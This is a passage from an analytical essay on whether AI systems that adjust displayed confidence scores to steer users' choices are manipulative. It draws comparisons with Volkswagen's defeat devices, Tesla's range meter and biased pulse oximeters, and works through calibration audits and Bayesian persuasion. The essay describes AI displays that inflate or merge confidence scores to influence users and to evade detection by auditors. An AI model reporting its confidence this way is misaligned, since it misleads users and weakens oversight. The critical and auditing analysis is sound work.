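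It is less clear whether they would condemn an adaptive score that improved users' decisions. Their definition refers to the manipulator's ends, and they say that only some nudges are manipulative. If users and the designer both want users to get accurate answers, their ends are the same. Yeung leaves less room for this defence. She sets out a critique in which a nudge that deliberately exploits cognitive weaknesses is deceptive even when its purpose is legitimate, because it bypasses the person's reasoning.

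### Four differences from a fixed gauge

Applied to confidence scores, these arguments yield four claimed differences from a gauge with a fixed error.

**The error varies by case.** One announcement about the Balmoral clock covers every reading, because the clock is always about three minutes fast. An operator could announce that it adjusts confidence scores to help people decide, but Carla still would not know whether the 76% in front of her had been adjusted. The moral issue is consent, since she can agree to the practice in general but cannot accept or refuse any single use of it.

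Yeung considers a similar notice for the cafeteria, telling customers that the manager has displayed healthier food more prominently to help them choose it. She allows that the notice may remove the objection that the nudge is hidden, but thinks it would also make the nudge work less well. She quotes the philosopher Bovens, who wrote that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". She doubts that notices achieve much for online services, because hardly anyone reads them. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. A label on each score, such as "raised from 70%", would solve the problem of consent but also undo the adjustment.

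**The error varies by person.** If Carla and Emil compared screens, she would see 76% and he would see 64% for the same answer from the same AI. Everyone who uses a fixed display sees the same distortion, so one user's complaint applies to all of them. With a personalised adjustment, a bad estimate harms the person whose ability was estimated wrongly, who may not know about it. Ma and colleagues warn that underestimating someone's ability could lead that person to accept wrong advice on a case they would have got right alone.

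Personalisation also requires the operator to collect data on the mistakes each user makes. Susser and colleagues point out that a manipulator needs this kind of information. A defender of personalisation can answer that treating people identically isn't always fair either, as Dan's case shows.

**The operator chooses the error for its effect on the user.** Unlike a speedometer's margin, the offset in an adaptive score comes entirely from a prediction of how the user will react, as the formula above shows. Critics see this as a failure of respect. Carla reads the score as evidence about the AI and weighs it against her own view, but the operator chose it to produce a particular result when she does. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) describes the deeper harm of online manipulation as a challenge to individual autonomy, beyond any economic loss.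 By that standard, Carla has a complaint even if she gets more answers right.

The Balmoral clock is a problem for this argument because railway officials also wanted to change what people did. Critics can reply that the clock's error is public and that it treats all travellers alike, but those differences are separate from the intention to influence people. That intention does not by itself distinguish an adaptive score from every accepted instrument that reads wrong.

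**The operator adjusts the system at scale and out of the user's view.** Yeung notes that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of users at once. Her example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people, without notifying them, to test whether the emotions in the feeds were contagious. The company claimed that they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Scale matters morally because one mistaken assumption or self-interested choice affects everyone who uses the system. The operator also knows a great deal about its users, who know very little about it.

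A carmaker has to keep a speedometer's error within a legal band that doesn't depend on who is driving. But the operator of an adaptive score could change the goal of the adjustment from better decisions to heavier use of its product, and users would still see an ordinary percentage. Scale alone can't distinguish the two displays, since carmakers also sell speedometers by the million and don't disclose the margins they choose.

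## The case that the line runs between fixed and changing adjustments, not between gauges and AI

A third view is that most of the differences the critic lists are real but don't separate instruments from AI. Car displays and medical devices have also had errors that vary, that users can't see and that suit the operator, and some adjustments to AI confidence are fixed rules that apply to everyone alike. On this view, a speedometer and a score altered by one unchanging rule are both acceptable, while an adaptive score and a gauge whose error shifts with the situation are equally objectionable. The argument is based on cases rather than on one author's account.

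It helps to sort the cases by whether the same true value always produces the same reading. It does on the Balmoral clock, which always shows noon as about three minutes past twelve. It also matters whether anybody meant the reading to be wrong.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. According to regulators quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, all of which follow a known pattern in the test. If the pattern matched, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level,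 according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The laboratory's instruments correctly measured what came out of the exhaust during the test. But regulators treated the result as a measure of what the car emits in use, and for that purpose it had an offset that depended on whether anyone was checking. If a car just met the limit in the laboratory and emitted 40 times the limit on the road, the test result was too low by 39 times the limit.

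Drivers were unlikely to notice, because cars have no dial for nitrogen oxides and repeating the official test would have given the official result. The discrepancy came out because, in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, examined emissions from cars in use. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators then demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 to a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests. Yacobucci (2015) reported to the US Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the software was in nearly half a million cars. The error was deliberate, and regulators treated it as a deception. American law bans such "defeat devices", and the California Air Resources Board's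 *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* called their use illegal and a threat to public health.

### Tesla's range meter

The evidence about Tesla is much less settled. An electric car's range meter converts the charge left in the battery into a distance. According to Reuters' *Tesla created secret team to suppress thousands of driving range complaints* (2023), Tesla decided about a decade earlier to show "rosy" distances on a full battery and more realistic ones once the charge fell below 50%. Reuters' source was one unnamed person familiar with an early design of the software, who said that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the order for marketing purposes. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, and Reuters could not establish whether the company still inflated the estimates.

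The same person said that Tesla had added a reserve of about 15 miles after the gauge reached zero, so that drivers would not get stranded. When the motoring website Edmunds drove Teslas past zero at Tesla's request, it found no fixed reserve. If these accounts are right, both the exaggeration and the reserve meant to make it safe varied.

There is better evidence for another fault, which is that some range meters don't fully account for cold. Recurrent, a company that analyses electric cars, collected data from more than 8,000 Teslas in 2022 and 2023. Their dashboard meters almost always showed more than 90% of the official range in both hot and cold weather, although cold can sharply reduce the real range. As an invented example, suppose a car shows 320 miles all year but can travel 300 miles in mild weather and 200 in the cold. The offset grows from 20 miles to 120 when the weather turns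 cold.

The meter's fault here was that it changed too little. Tesla's navigation system gives a separate estimate for a chosen destination that does allow for temperature. Recurrent's chief executive, Scott Case, called this estimate more realistic, though still usually too high. If the line depends on whether an adjustment is fixed, "fixed" must therefore describe the relation between the display and the truth, because the error can vary widely even when the display stays the same.

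Owners noticed that something was wrong. One of them, Alexandre Ponsin, bought a used Model 3 with an advertised range of 353 miles and sometimes got less than half of that on a trip from Colorado to California. He assumed the car was faulty. So many owners complained that Tesla set up a team to cancel their service appointments, and it was soon receiving up to 2,000 cases a week, according to Reuters' sources. Most of these cars probably needed no repair. The owners could not see why the range figure was wrong, and finding out depended on an insider.

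Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with issues related to the range display rather than the display itself. South Korea's competition authority fined Tesla about $2.1 million in 2023 over claims on its website, and the company publicly admitted to exaggerated advertising. Krisher (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was asking Tesla about vehicle range, among other things. In March 2024, a federal judge sent American owners' claims, including those about the dashboard figures, to individual arbitration because the owners had agreed to it when they bought their cars, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Owners Lose Class Action Lawsuit Over Battery Range* (2024). The motoring site EVMagz notes that the ruling did not address the substance of the claims. *Tesla Driving Range Class Action Claims Head to Arbitration* reports that twelve owners who sued Musk instead of the company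 also ended up in arbitration.

An Australian class action is more relevant because it challenges the range that the cars display above 50% charge. *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025, revised August 2026) reports that the parties are still exchanging evidence and that there has been no finding against Tesla. It is still undecided whether the range meter was a deception, an optimistic design or both.

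A different lawsuit describes something very like a personalised score. Two Californian owners allege that Tesla's odometers use "driver behavior multipliers" and overstate the distance travelled, so that warranties run out early. *Tesla Odometer Lawsuit Update* reports that the judge dismissed part of the case in September 2026 and let the rest continue. Nobody has proved the allegation. If an odometer did count a mile differently for different drivers, its owners would mind about as much as if an AI system had done it.

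### Errors that nobody seems to have intended

In the summer of 2010, buyers of the new iPhone 4 complained that its signal could suddenly plunge (Svensson, 2010, *Apple 'stunned' to find iPhones show too many bars*). Apple (2010) replied in an open letter that its formula for turning signal strength into bars was "totally wrong" and often showed two bars too many. Gripping almost any phone weakens its signal, but an iPhone in an area of weak reception could lose four or five bars at once because it had been showing too many.

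The wrong formula had been in every model since the first iPhone. It was therefore a fixed rule, and a given signal strength produced the same bars for every user, although the size of the error depended on the strength. Anyone who can compare the bars with a direct measurement of the signal can detect such an error. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Diagram*, names Richard Gaywood, a mobile network specialist who had spotted the lopsided formula before Apple admitted to it.

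Apple called the formula a mistake, apologised to worried customers and promised a free update with a formula recommended by the phone network AT&T. The letter contains no evidence beyond Apple's word that the error was accidental, and the extra bars did make the phones look good. But Apple treated the formula as a defect and corrected it, which counts against the view that a fixed rule is enough to make a wrong reading acceptable. The case isn't decisive, because customers were complaining about reception and did not know that the display overstated their signal.

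Pulse oximeters show the opposite pattern. These devices clip onto a finger and use light to estimate *oxygen saturation*, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The estimate can be too high for people with darker skin. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* traces the first report of this to 2005 and adds that the same researchers later found the largest errors when true saturation was below 80%, where a patient most needs a correct reading. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites specialists who say the first reports came nearly 40 years ago.

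In 2020, researchers compared about 48,000 oximeter readings from American hospitals with blood samples taken from the same patients within ten minutes of the readings. At one hospital, the oximeter showed a saturation of 92% to 96% while the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The gap was similar in a larger group of hospitals. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that the researchers pooled devices from several manufacturers, so their result does not show how any one model performs. It also cites a study of Covid-19 patients with true saturations of 85% to 89%, in which the oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8% in Asian patients, 3.9% in Black patients and 2.4% in White patients.

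An oximeter reading gives a patient no sign that it may be less accurate for them than for other patients. A doctor can catch a single wrong reading by ordering a blood test, but it takes many paired oximeter and blood readings to show that the errors vary with skin colour. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, concludes that low oxygen that oximeters miss is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence is too limited to say firmly how this affects their health.

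Regulators have treated the problem as a defect. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test their oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Its newer draft recommends 150 or more, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The FDA expects the changes to make oximeters more accurate across the range of skin colours. They are still only a proposal, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists completing them among the agency's second-tier priorities. Manufacturers were slow to follow the older advice. Sleep Review reports on a study that found that only 25% of the FDA's published summaries of oximeters approved since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour.

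### AI adjustments that stay the same

Some AI displays have the constancy that these instruments lacked. Examples include the rule that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested and the more familiar *temperature scaling*, a standard correction for overconfident models. Using answers they have already marked right or wrong, engineers find the single number T that brings the model's confidence closest to how often it was right. For a question with two possible answers, they then divide the log-odds of every later answer by T.

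A confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and dividing by T = 1.5 gives 1.46, or 81%. Similarly, 80% becomes 72% and 60% becomes 57%. The rule is the same for every user and invertible. A rule that always displays "likely" for anything between 70% and 90% is also fixed, but not invertible.

Temperature scaling and the Vodrahalli rule fall on the same side of the line between fixed and changing adjustments, although the first improves calibration and the second worsens it. When developers update the model, the old T may no longer fit, much as a speedometer's setting no longer fits after a change of tyres. Recalculating T every few months would make the adjustment a changing one, even though its only purpose is to keep the score calibrated. Few people would prefer to keep an outdated T just because it was constant.

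### What people objected to

On this view, the cases show that people reacted to whether the error varied, whether it was hidden and whose interest it served, not to the kind of device. The table compares the four cases with the two instruments that nobody minds.

| Display | Same true value, same reading? | What users knew of the error | Whom the error suited | What followed |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Balmoral clock | Yes, to within about a minute | It is public | Travellers | The hotel advertises it |
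| Speedometer | Nearly, within one car | Not its exact size | Drivers who trust it | The law permits it |
| iPhone signal bars | Yes | Nothing, apart from a few specialists | Apple | An apology and a new formula |
| Pulse oximeter | No, it varies with skin colour | Usually nothing | Nobody | Stricter tests, still in draft |
| Tesla range meter | No, it varies with the weather and allegedly with charge | That the range fell short, but not why | Tesla | Complaints and undecided lawsuits |
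| Volkswagen emissions test | No, it varied between test and road | Nothing | Volkswagen | A notice of violation and an admission |

The cases do support the negative claim that the kind of device matters little. A speedometer and a range meter can sit on the same dashboard and can both read high, yet the law allows this for the speedometer, while owners are suing over the range meter.

The role of variation is harder to establish. Volkswagen's software varied its behaviour, hid the variation and served the company, so the case can't show which of these mattered most. Apple's formula never varied, and Apple still had to apologise for it. The oximeter's error does vary from person to person, but no one gained by it. The concern is that some patients face more danger than others, and a manufacturer that was completely open about the error would face the same complaint.

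A navigation app constantly revises its arrival time without upsetting anyone, but this is weak evidence against the view that the line runs between fixed and changing adjustments, because the app is only keeping up with traffic. A fairer test would be an app that learned which users tend to leave late and told only them that the journey takes ten minutes longer than it does. Some people would be grateful for that and others insulted, but the dispute would be the same whether the app used an AI model or a simple timetable.

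The sample is also poor evidence of what variation does, because these cases came to light through complaints, measurements or lawsuits. If 100 displays had a varying error, 100 had a fixed one, and ten in each group caused a scandal, someone who searched the news for varying errors would find ten scandals and might blame the variation, though the fixed errors caused scandals just as often. Harmless errors and well-hidden ones rarely make the news. For example, Recurrent found that the range meter in the Hyundai Kona, another electric car, generally showed too little range, but Reuters mentions it only as a contrast with Tesla's.

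Intention and self-interest explain the reactions better than whether the error varied. Apple and the oximeter makers faced demands for a more accurate device, and it made little difference that one error was fixed and the other varied. Volkswagen was accused of cheating because it had built the error to deceive the people checking its cars. A company that inflated every confidence score by the same amount to sell more subscriptions would deserve the same suspicion as one that inflated scores user by user.

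Whether an adjustment is fixed may matter mainly because it affects how easily outsiders can discover an error. Once a specialist had worked out Apple's formula, the finding held for every iPhone that used it. Nobody could expose Volkswagen's software by repeating the official test, and the oximeter's bias became clear only after researchers compared thousands of readings across groups of patients. An adaptive confidence score would be even harder to examine, because its error could change again before anyone compared two users' screens.

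## What a displayed number still tells the user when the adjustment varies

A user can recover the model's confidence from an adjusted score only if no other confidence would have produced the same score. Adaptive adjustments easily break this condition, and some fixed ones do too.

### What a published rule preserves

A user who knows an invertible rule, such as the one with α = β = 1, can undo it and loses only the time that takes. Similarly, someone who reads a temperature in Fahrenheit has the same information as someone who reads it in Celsius.

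However, a fixed rule isn't always invertible. The formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used also allows α = 0, and with β = 1 every answer appears at 73%. Rounding loses some information too. If the display with α = β = 1 shows whole percentages, 94%, 95% and 96% all appear as 98%.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called information source A more informative than source B if a person with A can do at least as well on average as a person with B, whatever decision they face. He proved that this holds whenever a person with A could imitate B, adding random noise if necessary. For questions with two possible answers, he also proved the reverse, that A is more informative only if such an imitation is possible. The two-answer case includes confidence scores, because an AI's answer is either right or wrong.

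QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* illustrates the idea with someone who starts out 50% sure of something. One source moves her to 80% or 20%, and a weaker source moves her to 60% or 40%. She could imitate the weaker source by reversing the stronger one's signal at random a third of the time. But no processing could turn the weaker source into the stronger one because, in the lecture's words, "a garbling cannot restore what it discards". Some pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

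If the adjustment rule is invertible, anyone who knows it can compute the model confidence from the displayed number and vice versa, so the two are equally informative by Blackwell's test. If the rule maps several model confidences to the same displayed number, the display is less informative, because the user can't tell which of those confidences produced it.

### One display for two levels of confidence

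Suppose that an AI's model confidence is 95% for half of its answers and 65% for the other half, that both figures are calibrated, and that the system displays 80% for all of them. Out of 200 answers, about 95 of the 100 with higher confidence and 65 of the 100 with lower confidence are right. That makes 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the display passes a calibration check. But each displayed figure is 15 points away from the model confidence, too low for half of the answers and too high for the rest.

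The usual measure of calibration can't register this. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, define the basic version of *expected calibration error* as:

E|κ(p) − p|

Here p is the displayed confidence, κ(p) is the share of answers displayed at p that are right, and E is the average over all answers. In the example, p is always 80% and κ(p) is also 80%, so the calibration error is zero, although the average size of the offset is 15 points. Feng and Tang give an example with the same structure. Two equally common events lead to some outcome 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. A forecaster who says 60% in both cases is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 30% in the first case and 90% in the second.

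DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, applied Blackwell's comparison to calibrated forecasters. These range from a perfect forecaster, who only ever says 0% or 100% and is always right, to a "useless forecaster", who is calibrated but only repeats what the listener already believed. A user who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time overall learns nothing about its confidence from a display that always reads 80%. This loss of information is called *grouping loss*, the gap between the information available and the information the calibrated score uses. Tasche (2021) warns in *Calibrating sufficiently* that it is easy to overlook.

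A fixed rule, "always show 80%", could also produce this display, so variation is not the only way to lose information. But an adaptive display shows different model confidences as the same number in normal use. The procedure that Vodrahalli and colleagues used in their theoretical examples makes the smallest change that gets the user to follow the AI, and makes no change if following it would raise her expected penalty. Carla, when 65% sure of her own answer, follows the AI only when its displayed confidence is above 75%. She therefore sees 76% when the model's confidence is 70%, 72% or 74%. By the penalty formula given earlier, following the AI at a displayed 76% is worthwhile for her as long as the AI is right more than about 67.6% of the time. The 76% she sees could therefore stand for any model confidence from 68% to 76%, and she could not tell which even if she knew the whole procedure.

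Carla could notice a problem because all the changes in that range are upward, so her answers marked 76% will be right less than 76% of the time. The problem is harder to notice with the constant display of 80% because its errors cancel.

### What each person's records reveal

Whether the errors cancel for a user depends on which cases she gets. Suppose that Farah only has questions on which the model's confidence is 95%, that Greg only has questions on which it is 65%, and that both see 80% every time. If they find out which answers were right, after 100 answers Farah will have counted about 95 correct and Greg about 65. Farah can learn to add 15 points and Greg to subtract 15, as a traveller in Edinburgh subtracts three minutes. The feedback gives them enough information to do this, though whether people actually do is a question for experiments.

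They need a fair number of answers to detect the error. After 20 answers, Farah should have seen about 19 correct, but 19 or 20 would be correct about 7% of the time even if the displayed 80% were accurate. Neither can tell from their own record that the other's error is in the opposite direction.

Hana gets both sorts of question, mixed at random. Of her 200 answers marked 80%, about 160 are right. Each of these answers has an 80% chance of being right, so her sequence of right and wrong answers has the same statistical pattern as one from an AI whose model confidence is always 80%. A longer record would only make her more certain that the display was accurate. Combining her record with the other two doesn't help either, since 95 + 65 + 160 makes 320 correct out of 400, which is also 80%.

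The table shows who can detect each type of adjustment. It assumes that outcomes become known and that users and auditors don't know the rule. The pooled records list displayed confidence and outcomes for all users, without names, dates or details of the cases. The auditor in the last column also has the model confidence for every answer, which the operator has to provide.

| Adjustment | User with her own record | Auditor with pooled records | Auditor with the model confidence |
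|--|--|--|--|
| Fixed and invertible | Yes, given enough answers | Yes, and sooner | Yes, and can work out the rule |
| Personalised, constant for each user | Yes, but not that other users' offsets differ | Not if the offsets cancel across users | Yes, and can compare users if the records name them |
| Case by case | Not if the offsets cancel at each displayed number | Not if the offsets cancel | Yes, but may not find out what triggers each offset |
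| Re-tuned over time | Only if each setting lasts long enough and she separates the periods | Not if the offsets cancel across periods | Yes, and can trace the changes if the records have dates |

Re-tuning can hide an adjustment, just as mixing cases can. If the model's confidence in the answers a user sees at 80% is 95% until June and 65% afterwards, the displayed number looks accurate in her record for the whole year. If she had learned by June to add 15 points, her estimates would have been 30 points too high in July.

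"Yes" in the first two columns means that the person can detect poor calibration, but not necessarily an adjustment. If answers marked 92% are right only 80% of the time, a designer may have raised a calibrated 80%, or the model may be overconfident and the designer may have left its score alone. The user can subtract 12 points in either case. Only the auditor who has the model confidence can tell which happened, and only by checking the outcomes too, because honest temperature scaling also creates an offset between the model confidence and the displayed number.

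### Calibration within groups

An auditor without the model confidence can do better by sorting the records into groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea in work on discrimination. A lender's algorithm might give everyone in a community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. This prediction is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but it harms members who are much more likely than average to repay. To prevent this, the paper proposed *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and there can be a great many of them.

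If each user counts as a group, the displays that Farah and Greg see fail this test. Hana's display fails only if the groups are based on her questions. Suppose her questions are about photographs, and the model confidence is 95% for sharp ones and 65% for blurred ones. An auditor who sorts the answers displayed to her at 80% by sharpness will find that about 95% are right for sharp photographs and about 65% for blurred ones, without seeing the model confidence. Hana could do the same if she thought of it. To pass the test in both groups, the system would have to display something close to 95% and 65%, the scores it started with.

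Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to process any existing predictor so that it becomes multicalibrated without becoming less accurate, measured by the squared distance from the true probabilities. An operator therefore can't easily object that this stricter test would make the predictions worse. The operator would, however, give up the freedom to adjust scores for their effect on users.

The test works only for groups that are large enough and can be identified from information available before the outcome. Calibration within every possible subgroup can't be achieved with a small sample, because it would amount to perfect prediction. An auditor who collected only the answers that turned out to be right would find 100% accuracy, which would prove nothing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another,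 and is right about both probabilities. The first city's mayor might complain that its sunny days had been given a higher chance of rain than sunny days in the other city, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

Small adjustments are also much harder to find than large ones. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) notes that auditing gets harder as the errors get smaller and as the collection of groups grows. As a rule of thumb from sampling statistics, detecting a gap of 1.5 points takes about a hundred times as many answers as detecting one of 15. An adaptive system could also base its adjustments on something that only the operator records, such as how long Hana hesitated before answering, and outsiders then couldn't form the groups needed to detect them.

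### What the merged display does to decisions

Suppose Hana believes she is right 75% of the time and follows the AI whenever it displays more than that. With the original scores, she follows the AI on the 95% questions and keeps her own answer on the 65% questions. With the merged display, she follows it on everything and is right 80% of the time. Whether this helps her depends on her actual accuracy, which is assumed in the table to be the same for both kinds of question.

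| Hana's real accuracy alone | With the original scores | With 80% on every answer | Change |
|--|--|--|--|
| 75% | 85% | 80% | −5 points |
| 65% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 55% | 75% | 80% | +5 points |

If Hana judges her own accuracy correctly, the original scores give her (95 + 75) / 2 = 85%, which is 5 points more than the merged display. If she is actually right only 55% of the time, the original scores give her (95 + 55) / 2 = 75%, which is 5 points less than the merged display, because she rejects the AI on questions where it is more accurate than she is. The break-even point is 65%, the AI's accuracy on the questions where the two displays lead her to different choices.

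Blackwell's result concerns people who make the best use of the information they have, so it does not rule out the last row, where Hana does better with less information. That Hana thinks she is right 75% of the time but is right only 55% of the time. If she knew her real accuracy, she would follow the AI on every question and reach 80% with the original scores. Correcting her estimate of her own accuracy would therefore help her as much as altering the display, without harming the Hana who is right 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues attempted this kind of correction with dials that showed users an estimate of their own accuracy.

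The merged display can't help both versions of Hana, so an operator who uses it for her benefit needs to know her accuracy on the 65% questions better than she does. The operator can't infer that accuracy from her behaviour, because both versions make the same choices, and would have to check Hana's own answers against the outcomes.

### Persuading someone who knows the rule

An operator may also want Hana to follow the AI for reasons of its own. Merging scores would help with that even if she knew exactly how they were merged. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*, after a model in which one party designs a source of information and another, who knows the design, updates their beliefs correctly and then acts.

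*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

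Out of 100 defendants, this investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how it works and correctly concludes that each of these 60 people has a 50% chance of being guilty. That is just enough to convict, because in the model an undecided judge sides with the prosecutor. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Her verdict is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

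Similarly, if the operator told Hana that her merged display shows 80% for two sorts of answer, one right 95% of the time and the other 65%, she would still follow every answer, since 80% is more than the 75% she expects of herself. Merging therefore differs from the inflation that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested. Publishing an invertible rule weakens its effect because users can undo it, but users who know about a merger still can't tell which sort of answer they are seeing, so its effect remains intact.

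A user's full knowledge does limit what the operator can achieve. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average the 30% she started with, as they do in the example with 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero. Likewise, an operator can't make a well-informed user more confident in every answer. It can only get the user to follow weak answers by showing them with the same number as strong ones. If Hana followed the AI only when her confidence was at least 75%, the operator could group each 95% answer with two 65% answers, because the three average 75%. A third weak answer would lower the average to 72.5%, and she would stop following.

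Users of real systems seldom know the rule, and most could not do the calculation if they did. Feng and Tang therefore require instead that displays be calibrated to within a set tolerance, so that users can take them at face value. They find that when a self-interested operator's payoff depends only on what the user does, its best strategy under the basic measure of error is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately. They also construct a case in which the user is better off with some tolerance than with none, because the extra freedom changes which display is best for the operator. Their results show that a calibration requirement restrains an operator without making its interests the same as the user's.

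*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) defines a predictor as *decision-calibrated* if its predictions are right on average across all the cases in which a given user would choose a given action. Hana's display meets this condition because she follows the AI on every question and it is right 80% of the time, as displayed. The condition ensures that she couldn't do better by switching to her own answer on every question. But it doesn't ensure that the display distinguishes 95% from 65%, which would have let her switch only on the half where the AI is right 65% of the time.

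### Why a warning light is different

A defender can object that ordinary instruments discard far more information than this. A car's low-fuel light reduces every fuel level to on or off, which loses much more detail than showing both 95% and 65% as 80%, and drivers don't feel deceived by it.

Discarding information is not in itself deceptive, as the objection says. Drivers know that a fuel warning light is either on or off and that each state covers a range. If the light comes on at 8 litres, they take it to mean 8 litres or less, not an exact measurement. But a percentage looks like an assessment of the particular answer beside it, and nothing on Hana's screen suggests that her 80% stands for either 95% or 65%. A display that read "between 65% and 95%" would discard the same information, but Hana could see that it was missing.

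The displayed 80% is still calibrated here, which means only that 80% of such answers are right. American television forecasters, as DeGroot mentions, give the chance of rain only to the nearest 10%, and nobody calls that dishonest. Calibration is a reasonable defence of a system that has no better figure to offer, but it is less convincing when the operator has a better figure for every answer, 15 points away from the one displayed.

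A low-fuel light also keeps its meaning because its threshold is fixed. Suppose software moved the threshold between 3 and 8 litres depending on how each driver tended to respond to warnings. With 5 litres left, the light might then be on or off. An unlit light, which used to mean that more than 8 litres remained, would guarantee only that more than 3 remained. Most drivers could still check the fuel gauge, but Hana has no equivalent unless the system also shows her the model confidence.

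## Whether users can notice an adjustment and correct for it

In principle, Farah and Greg could learn from outcomes to correct their displays, and Hana could not. Real people, though, may learn much less than their records would allow. The critic claims that people can learn to correct for a fixed error but not for an adaptive one. Experiments show that people can learn to correct for some fixed errors under easy conditions, but there is only indirect evidence about adaptive errors.

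### Learning a fixed distortion from feedback

The most encouraging experiment is by Li and Steyvers. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

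Each of the 200 participants saw one of four kinds of score, and the kind never changed during the experiment.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|--|--|--|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the reversed score, low confidence meant the AI was probably right. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, which the researchers defined as accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% failed in the other groups.

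The researchers explain the learning with two numbers that a person adjusts over time. *Baseline trust*, b, is how far the person believes the AI regardless of its score, and *sensitivity*, w, is how strongly they respond to differences between scores:

log-odds(v) = b + w · log-odds(c)

Here c is the displayed confidence and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. After each round, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is the prediction error, and it changes both numbers:

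new b = b + α · (g − v)

new w = w + α′ · (g − v) · log-odds(c)

The learning rates α and α′ set the size of each step. They vary from person to person and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI starts with typical values for baseline trust (b = 0.62) and sensitivity (w = 0.5). She reads a displayed 60% as about 69%. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.69. At the learning rates estimated for her group, 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, b falls to 0.30 and w hardly changes. She would now read 60% as 62%, and 90% as 80%, down from 85%, although she has not seen a 90% answer fail. By the last round, average baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9.

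With the reversed score, participants who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, which means they were reading the scale backwards. Those who failed ended with a sensitivity close to zero, because they had stopped using the score without finding out what it meant.

Because the model has only two adjustable numbers, it can describe only one relation between displayed confidence and accuracy at a time. It can't represent a case where a displayed 80% corresponds to 95% accuracy for sharp photographs and 65% for blurred ones. Someone who learned exactly as the model does would settle on a figure between the two. People can notice what kind of question they are answering, so they may do better than the model, but the experiment gave them no reason to try.

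### Why the task was easy

Li and Steyvers deliberately made the signals easy to separate. Someone who knew the pattern perfectly could have judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time. For the overconfident AI, the published settings imply that answers marked 60% were right about 1% of the time and answers marked 80% about 95% of the time. Participants therefore only needed to find a dividing line between 70% and 80%, then call the AI right above it and wrong below it. Correcting for an altered score would require learning something like "80% means 70%", which participants did not have to do.

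Such a large error shows up quickly. If answers marked 60% were right 60% of the time, four in a row would be wrong less than 3% of the time, so four straight failures are a strong hint that the stated confidence is too high. The researchers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. They also note that participants made no predictions of their own, whereas a user at work can often check an answer independently.

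### What people notice without feedback

Ordinary use is closer to an experiment from Singapore by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and individual scores fell within 15 points of that average.

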